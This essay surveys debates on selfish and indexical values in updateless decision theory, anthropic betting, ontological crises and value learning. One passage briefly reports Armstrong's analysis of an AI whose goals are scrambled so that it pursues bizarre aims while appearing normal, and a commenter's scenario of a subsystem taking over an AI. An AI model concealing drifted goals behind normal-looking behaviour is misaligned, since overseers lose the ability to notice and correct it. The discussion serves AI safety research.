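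His results are easiest to follow in a problem that also opens the LessWrong post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads or two on tails, in identical-looking cells. Each person may buy a ticket that pays 1 on tails. People who want the largest total for everyone should pay up to 2/3, as in the Sleeping Beauty case, while people who care about the average should pay only up to 1/2.

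The first version of Armstrong's paper treated selfish people like those who care about the average. Dai asked about a selfish person who learns that she is in room 1, which is occupied however the coin lands, and who can pay x for a ticket that pays 1 on *heads*. Armstrong calculated that before learning her room, she should plan to buy if x is below 2/3. On heads she would gain 1 − x, and on tails there is only an even chance that she would be the person paying, so her expected loss is x/2. Once she knows she is in room 1, she would lose all of x on tails, so her limit drops to 1/2. Armstrong explained that learning her room changes her utility as well as her information. She is behaving like an agent of Dai's third design.

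Dai then argued that the approach fails even in ordinary cases. Suppose someone tosses a coin, tells 99 people how it landed and tells one person the opposite. You hear "heads." Intuitively, a ticket paying $1 on heads is worth up to 99 cents to you. But a selfish agent who must average over everyone who might be her would average over the people who heard "heads." At a price of x dollars, they gain 1 − x each if the coin landed heads, and the single misinformed person loses x if it landed tails. She breaks even at x = 1/2, so she should pay no more than 50 cents. Armstrong replied that averaging over all 100 people gives the intuitive 99 cents. Dai answered that the same method would then give 2/3 instead of 1/2 in room 1, so it could not be the rule in the paper.

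The discussion under *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* raised a further problem. Armstrong had equated selfish people with average utilitarians by comparing their utilities only in worlds where they exist, but updateless reasoning also requires a utility for worlds where they do not. He returned to the subject on 27 October 2014 in the post "'Solving' selfishness for UDT," and the 2017 version of his paper distinguishes two kinds of selfishness.

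Physical and psychological selfishness differ in how Sleeping Beauty values a world that contains only her exact double, whom Armstrong calls Snow White. If Beauty is physically selfish, she doesn't care about that world, because she isn't in it. If she is psychologically selfish, she values whichever of the two exists, because their minds are the same. When both exist, she cares only about herself in either case. The table again uses the ticket that pays 1 on tails.

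| Beauty's preferences | Heads, only Beauty exists (probability 1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Average welfare | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Physically selfish | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Psychologically selfish | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

Two people who both call themselves selfish may therefore bet differently. To get the selfish results, Armstrong also needed the principle that agents facing the same linked choices with the same utilities should decide in the same way, whatever their other differences. He suggested that selfish agents could regard this as a deal they would all want everyone to follow. In a footnote he concluded that selfishness is "not a stable concept," because agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so. This conclusion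 is close to Dai's view that selfish agents want to modify themselves, though Armstrong reached it through the definition of the self.

### What updateless theories leave out

In his 2023 retrospective on UDT, Dai listed seven major problems he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would solve, before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. The first was that "Indexical values are not reflectively consistent." He wrote that UDT avoids this problem by implicitly assuming that the agent has no indexical values.

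The assumption lies in the utility function's input. UDT's function, U(E), takes a complete history of the world and returns a number. A selfish agent would need something like U(E, i), where i says which person in that history is the agent. Two copies that share U(E) must agree on which histories are better, but copies that share U(E, i) can disagree because each fills in a different i. UDT also implies that rival rules of anthropic reasoning are really different preferences, and Dai's third problem was where those preferences are supposed to come from.

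One commenter replied to Dai by comparing selfishness toward copies to impatience: two copies are in conflict across space, much as an impatient person is in conflict with her later self. The commenter argued that committing to care about your copies is always sensible, and that a rational agent would resolve the conflict by negotiating with itself. Another commenter observed that non-indexical values can cause trouble too, since an altruist who updates is also inconsistent. That is correct, because an altruist who learns that the coin landed tails also sees no benefit in paying Omega. The altruist can avoid the inconsistency by not updating, but a selfish agent would also have to change what it values.

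*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes the role of shared values precise by studying when an agent has no wish to modify its later self. Its simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, and assumes that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is one without it that produces the same behaviour and therefore has the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

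The theorem uses one utility function and one set of initial probabilities for all of the agent's decisions. It doesn't cover Dai's egoist, because her two copies would evaluate the same outcome differently. Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of UDT as utilitarianism applied to one's possible selves. They call their proofs sketches, and they find this one unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes everything in advance and no later self has to earn the earlier self's trust.

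### Is it a mistake to update?

An egoist might accept all of this and see no reason to change. The most developed defence of that attitude is *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024), which defends agents that follow evidential decision theory and also update on the fact that they exist, using SIA or a version of SSA.

The standard objection is that someone can exploit these agents. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty accepts a bet that wins about $15 on heads and loses about $15 on tails. At each waking, she is offered another bet that loses about $20 on heads and wins about $5 on tails. Each bet has a few cents added in her favour. Under SIA, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes. She also knows that, on tails, if she accepts now she will accept at both wakings, so she counts the $5 twice. Her expected gain is 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = 0 before the extra cents,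 so she accepts. But she then loses about $5 in total however the coin lands.

DiGiovanni replies that Beauty would refuse this combination if she could commit herself on Sunday. If she could not, she no longer has the Sunday point of view when she wakes, and the second bet is good given what she now believes. He also points out that the objection assumes she cares about her other waking self. If she counted only the present waking's winnings, she would expect to lose about $3.33 (1/3 × −$20 + 2/3 × $5) and would turn the bet down. DiGiovanni thinks it strange that what she ought to believe about the coin should depend on how altruistic she is.

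In the discussion below the post, Dai argued that agents will often expect their future selves to be better at working out details but to have different aims, which gives them reason to make themselves updateless and remove their indexical values. Most agents at most times would then be descended from ones that had done so, and Dai found it odd that updating could be correct if hardly anyone did it. DiGiovanni answered that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them, and that nobody has bound him. Dai allowed that updating might be right for people with indexical values, but this left open whether it is right to have such values. He said he was "in essentially the same epistemic position" as in 2011.

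He then gave a new version of the argument for rewinding. Suppose you resolve that if you ever conclude that updatelessness is right, you will adopt it from today's point of view, using the probabilities you assign now. When that day comes, you might reflect that you would have made the same resolution at 15 if you had known about the idea, regard the fact that you didn't as a historical accident, and act as though you had. DiGiovanni saw nothing to correct, because although a hypothetical predecessor who didn't yet know who he would be might call his choices a mistake, he does not share that predecessor's point of view. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have the power to lock in their values.

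DiGiovanni's answer is coherent, and it shows that inconsistency over time does not by itself prove that an egoist is mistaken today. It is weaker as advice about the future, because DiGiovanni agrees that an agent should bind its later selves if it can. The disagreement is about whether people should also honour commitments they never made. Dai thought no decision theory could answer this for them, because the conscious mind is guided by ideas, including philosophical ones in some people, and these may still change.

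In November 2025 Dai published a list of problems he had spent much of his career trying to clarify for himself and others. It included problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas, such as utilitarianism and his own updateless decision theory.

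## When human values refer to things that physics does not contain

In his third post, in late 2012, Dai wrote that the problems of selfishness and of the nature of pain and pleasure might both be examples of the ontological crises that de Blanc had described in artificial agents. De Blanc had ended by asking how people reinterpret their values. Dai took up that question, but he wasn't sure that people have any algorithm for doing so.

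The post opens with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world consists of everyday objects that obey something like high-school physics, plus some rudimentary psychology for people and pets. Its utility function takes these objects as input, along with properties such as shape and colour. Then a prankster "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics. The utility function now receives particles instead of coins and returns an error, and the robot crashes. The new model is more accurate, but the robot has no rule for which arrangements of particles count as a coin.

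### Self, Other People and Dumb Matter

Dai thought that people are like the robot before the prank. The models they use from day to day divide the world into Self, Other People and Dumb Matter and treat all three as basic, although nature doesn't divide cleanly this way. Human values seem to be defined over these models, to the extent that humans have utility functions at all. In such a model, the amount of pain someone feels is like a tag attached to that person, but a list of particles with their positions and velocities contains no such tags.

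Selfishness is simple in the everyday model, because a person only has to treat the object labeled "SELF" differently from other objects. An AI whose model contained only particles would first have to inherit or learn a detailed description of itself. The same problem limits the reply to Dai's 2011 post that a brain can simply point to its owner, since the pointer works only inside a model that already contains persons.

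One reader remarked that he had no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. Dai's explanation was that instead of replacing their old ontology and values, people add a few heuristics that use physics when they need a better prediction, an approach he called "rather clever." For example, a doctor can calculate a dose of anaesthetic without deciding which movements of particles constitute pain.

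Another reader pointed out that babies may have to learn that hidden objects still exist. This greatly changes their model of the world, but it seems implausible that their values change with it, so people seem to get through this crisis easily. Every generation of our ancestors went through it, so evolution had plenty of time to make it go smoothly, whereas nobody has yet had to decide what to do about copied people.

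Dai expected the workaround to fail in a future where people run as huge numbers of copies, have unfamiliar kinds of minds, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries between individuals. A commenter illustrated this with equality. Political equality assumes that nobody can copy, split or merge a mind. If everyone's views should get equal weight, it is unclear whether a person who makes a thousand copies of herself gets a thousand votes, or how many votes two merged minds get.

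The reader who felt no crisis asked for a problem that people have today. Dai offered two examples, which were deciding when a fetus or baby becomes capable of pain that matters morally and deciding which animals are capable of it. The reader answered that a fetus's pain matters more and more as the fetus develops. When someone else asked at what month the suffering of 100 fetuses equals the suffering of one newborn, the reader asked how many people had ever needed to calculate that. The reader granted that a superintelligence with a million copies might have moral problems of this sort, but saw no reason to solve them for it. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how urgent these problems are.

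### Why losing God is different

The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. A believer's goals may stop making sense, and she has to rebuild her preferences around a new view of the world. Dai did not consider this a severe crisis, if it was one at all. A world of Gods, Self, Other People and Dumb Matter is very similar to a world of Self, Other People and Dumb Matter, which is the same world with the number of gods set to zero. Both are very different from a world of particles.

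Even a small change in what someone believes exists can have large effects. Suppose a believer compares options first by how likely they are to displease God, and considers everything else only to break ties. Real options are almost never exactly tied, so her other preferences hardly ever decide anything. Once she stops believing, they decide everything, and she may never have thought them through. But unlike the robot's, her utility function still ranks her options.

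The commenter Karl thought Dai had the difficulty backwards. If pain is real, he argued, it must reduce to physical and logical facts, so in principle we can rewrite a utility function that refers to pain in fundamental terms. He said we can't do that for a God who doesn't exist, yet people cope with losing their belief in God. Dai asked whether anyone had managed such a reduction even for "apple", and whether the word covers an apple carved out of marble or one in virtual reality. Usually it doesn't matter what we call such things, but it does when our values depend on the word. Karl conceded that nobody has reduced any such concept all the way to physics, though he thought people had made partial progress.

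Dai's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. Someone who learns that God does not exist has a definite answer and can turn to whatever else she cares about. This is not true of pain, because after learning that it is a pattern of particles, she still cares about it but no longer knows exactly what she cares about.

### No translation, or too many

Dai also thought that LessWrong's readers dismissed nihilism too quickly. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so only a principled translation of their values into a new ontology would satisfy them. But evolution, which is neither benevolent nor farsighted, built our existing models piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate values defined in terms of them. If other approaches to moral philosophy also fail, we may be able to do no better than the robot, and "existential angst" would be a reasonable response. Eliezer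 Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had worried that a real AI in this situation might do something worse than crash. Dai asked why anyone should then be confident that humans would get their ordinary morality back. He offered all this as a possibility and allowed that despair might be premature.

Dai's worry would remain even if every human already agreed on values, since they could all share a value that has no clear meaning in a better model. A more familiar argument for nihilism about values starts from the thesis that intelligence and values are independent, which implies that further thought won't make different minds converge. Human Iterations' *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) treats this as the baseline argument.

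One critic thought the problem had too many solutions. Suppose we require only that the robot's translated goal still makes it collect coins in an ordinary house. If there are ten kinds of unfamiliar object, and each may or may not count as a coin, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 translations meet the requirement. The critic didn't expect further requirements to narrow these to one, unless we took "the tragic step" of demanding that only one translation be possible.

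But Dai's demand for a principled translation comes close to that step. A crisis can arise only for a person who needs a reason to prefer one of the 1,024 to the others, because that person may have no acceptable option. So the two descriptions are compatible, and the disagreement is over how much arbitrariness people can accept.

A formula that another commenter proposed shows how the arbitrariness comes in. He suggested valuing other agents by how closely they resemble him:

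U(me) + (|AGENT ∩ ME| / |ME|) × U(agent),

where ME and AGENT are the sets of each one's thoughts, experiences and actions. An exact copy gets full weight, which seems sensible. But so does any mind that contains all of his experiences along with a million others, and a newborn gets almost none. (He wanted to correct for the second problem by considering what the agent will become.) Dividing by the number of items in the two sets combined would solve the first problem, but nothing in physics favours one denominator over the other.

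Some readers accepted a limited nihilism. One called himself an old-fashioned humanist about the people of 2012, but thought that after a full ontological crisis it would be meaningless to ask what we ought to do. Another said he was miserable for two weeks after concluding that life had no point, then realized that he cared about things anyway because he was built that way. His recovery shows that people can go on caring without a cosmic justification, but it doesn't settle what they should do about pain in a merged mind.

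Two days after the post, Dai warned in *Beware Selective Nihilism* against rejecting only some of the values that refer to things physics does not contain. Yudkowsky had argued that physical continuity is not worth caring about when you consider stepping into a teleporter, because fundamental physics does not contain it. Dai replied that fundamental physics does not contain pain or happiness either, so the same reasoning would rule out caring about them too. He recommended keeping all our apparent values until we better understand how to deal with ontological crises in general.

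### From the world to the map to the judgment

According to the most technical reply, values never lose their meaning. The world produces the map in your head through a process M, and you judge what is on the map through a process J. Composing them gives J∘M, which takes the world itself as input and returns a judgment. On this view, your values were always about the physical world, and you have only learned a new way to describe them.

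Dai asked what M could be, given that it must accept any possible state of the world. The commenter answered that as people learn more, they can describe in more detail how their judgments depend on the world. In the commenter's view, the sense of crisis comes afterwards, when people examine their own way of judging, dislike parts of it, and don't know what to change.

J∘M has the same form as de Blanc's translated utility function, with a human brain as the translator, and Dai's question identifies a real gap. A brain makes maps only of worlds that contain it, so M gives no output for a future in which every mind has merged with others. The map can also be wrong. If someone deceives you into thinking that a suffering friend is happy, your map shows a happy friend and J's output is favorable. To exclude the deceived brain, we need to say when a map is correct, which requires already knowing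 which physical states count as a friend in pain. The reply shows that learning physics need not make existing judgments meaningless, but it doesn't settle the new cases.

Karl thought that ordinary moral argument could settle those cases. His example was Yudkowsky's fictional pebblesorters, who care about making "correct" heaps of pebbles. The correct heaps always contain a prime number of pebbles. The pebblesorters have no general definition of correctness, but they accept that a heap of 6 is wrong because 6 = 2 × 3, so an observer can infer that they want prime heaps. People who argue about morality may likewise be approximating some ideal calculation, which might determine what counts as "pain".

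Dai replied that this works for arithmetic because the ideal doesn't depend on the order in which you hear the arguments and there are no similar alternatives to it. He doubted that either was true of morality, and noted that mathematicians still disagree about what set theory describes. Karl cited moral agreement and moral progress as evidence, but Dai asked which agreements he meant and pointed to an argument against moral progress.

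The history of such debates only modestly supports Karl. Another commenter observed that when people learn that they are physical systems, some deny it, some redefine free will to fit, and some conclude that free will was a confusion from the start. It is hard to say which group has handled the crisis successfully. The commenter thought that society splits into camps, one of which eventually wins for sociological reasons. People clearly revise their concepts piece by piece, but they may not be converging on a correct translation.

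### Why a corridor is easier than pain

Bayesian Investor complains in *Ontological Crises* (2018) that descriptions of these crises usually use examples where it is moderately obvious what humans would want. De Blanc's corridor is one such example, because the agent's sensors detect what it wants.

We can't observe another person's pain directly, so we infer it from cries, words, injuries and a nervous system like our own. In healthy adults these signs usually occur together, so we rarely have to decide which matters. A fetus, an animal or a simulated person has only some of them. One commenter asked at which stage of a processor's work a simulated person's experience would occur, and how much rounding error would turn that person into noise.

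Two translations could do equally well by de Blanc's measure and still differ on whether a simulated person is in pain. His weighted averages can also produce values that nobody ever held. Suppose the old utility function subtracts one point for each person in pain, and the best translation treats a merged mind as one person with 50% probability and as two with 50%. Pain in the merged mind then counts as −1.5.

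Dai ended his post with the hope that a single algorithm for moving between any two ontologies might solve many ethical problems. He presented this as a possible alternative to more direct moral philosophy and did not claim it was the right approach. The example of pain suggests that such an algorithm would need information about which translations people could accept, as well as which ones predict well.

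### Teaching human concepts to an AI

Value learning, in which an AI works out what to value from evidence about people, raises the same difficulty. People express what they want in terms of friends, pain and money, and the AI has to find what those words refer to in its own model.

Early work on this drew more on de Blanc than on Dai. In 2011, the year before Dai's post, Armstrong called de Blanc's approach sensible and listed the possible results of a failed translation. He thought an AI that could no longer understand the world would be harmless, but that this outcome was very unlikely. If the crisis scrambled the AI's goals so much that its actions could not affect them, it would probably do nothing. If its actions could still affect the scrambled goals, the danger was very high, though people might notice its bizarre aims. He rated the danger highest when the new goals were the old ones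 plus a lot of noise, because the AI would then look almost normal.

Some of his readers doubted the reassuring cases. One argued that if an AI's top-level goals failed, a subsystem such as its memory manager might keep running and end up directing the whole AI. Another objected to the setup, arguing that an AI whose goals and hypotheses share one ontology can never leave it, and will either explain everything in the old terms or become increasingly confused. Its goals would remain well defined, but might no longer match what its designers meant.

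The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where de Blanc had worked, called the general problem "ontology identification." In *The Value Learning Problem* (2016), the institute's Nate Soares imagined programmers who want a machine to make diamonds. They label their training examples by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the machine's model of physics isn't built from atoms, the machine must find the carbon in that model before it can use the labels.

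LessWrong's wiki lists Dai's post among the notable ones on ontological crises, along with Armstrong's. Later writers have worked on the same problem, though that isn't evidence that they got it from Dai. John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people's values depend on hidden variables in their own models of the world, and that these variables may not correspond to anything in an AI's model, or in reality.

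In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell found conditions under which translation must succeed. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X and Y, but explain them with different hidden variables, A and B. Suppose also that you can work out Alice's A from X alone or from Y alone, and that once you know Bob's B, learning X doesn't help you predict Y any better. Then B determines A, because with B fixed, X and Y vary independently, but you can still work out the same A from either one, so A can't vary.

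The temperature of a gas at rest is a good example. You can measure it in either half of the container, and it accounts for what the halves have in common. Any model that fully explains this connection must contain something that determines the temperature. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, whose goal was to keep a region at a certain temperature, although the theorem assumes that both parties make nearly the same predictions. Pain may meet the conditions among ordinary people, since a face and a spoken report both reveal it fairly well, but such signs no longer agree in the cases that worried Dai.

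The AI researcher Richard Ngo was more pessimistic in 2022. He argued that human values began as rough heuristics, which tend not to survive a deeper understanding. Someone who disapproves of betting, for instance, may learn that every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet. One reader answered that betting is quite different from buying groceries. Another compared a believer who loses faith in God to a child who comes home to find that his mother hasn't baked the promised cake. The child's values are the same, but the world contains less of what he values. But a third reader noted that a robot that valued only pleasant experiences would have nothing left to pursue if it learned that its universe contained none.

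A reader gave the best answer to Ngo by objecting to the choice of model. Happiness is a useful part of many models of human beings. If a future decision-maker switched to models that omitted it, this reader would see that as violating his preferences about how others should understand him. De Blanc assumed that an agent first adopts the most accurate ontology and then translates its values. But if people also care about which concepts an AI uses to describe them, the choice of ontology partly depends on values.

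Much of the older work was about a hypothetical AI with a hand-written utility function and an alien model of physics. Today's language models learn many human concepts from human writing. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du and colleagues had models pick the odd one out from sets of three, drawn from 1,854 objects. The models' millions of choices implied groupings similar to those people make. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani and colleagues found that language models form broad categories much like human ones but miss finer distinctions, such as how typical a robin is as a bird. These results make it less likely that an AI would fail to find "coin" or "apple" in its model of the world. They are weaker evidence about pain in unfamiliar minds, because humans have no settled concept of it for a model to learn.

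Dai had feared that the object labeled "SELF" would not survive a better model of the world. In *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, published in June 2025, the researcher Jan Kulveit raised a different concern, arguing that people press their own idea of a single, lasting self on AI systems. That idea suits an organism with one body and one life, but it fits poorly with a model that can run many conversations at once, and whose "self" could be its weights, the character it plays or one conversation. Kulveit worried that AIs would adopt the human idea anyway, because they learn from what people write and expect, and that they might acquire needless fears and suffering with it.
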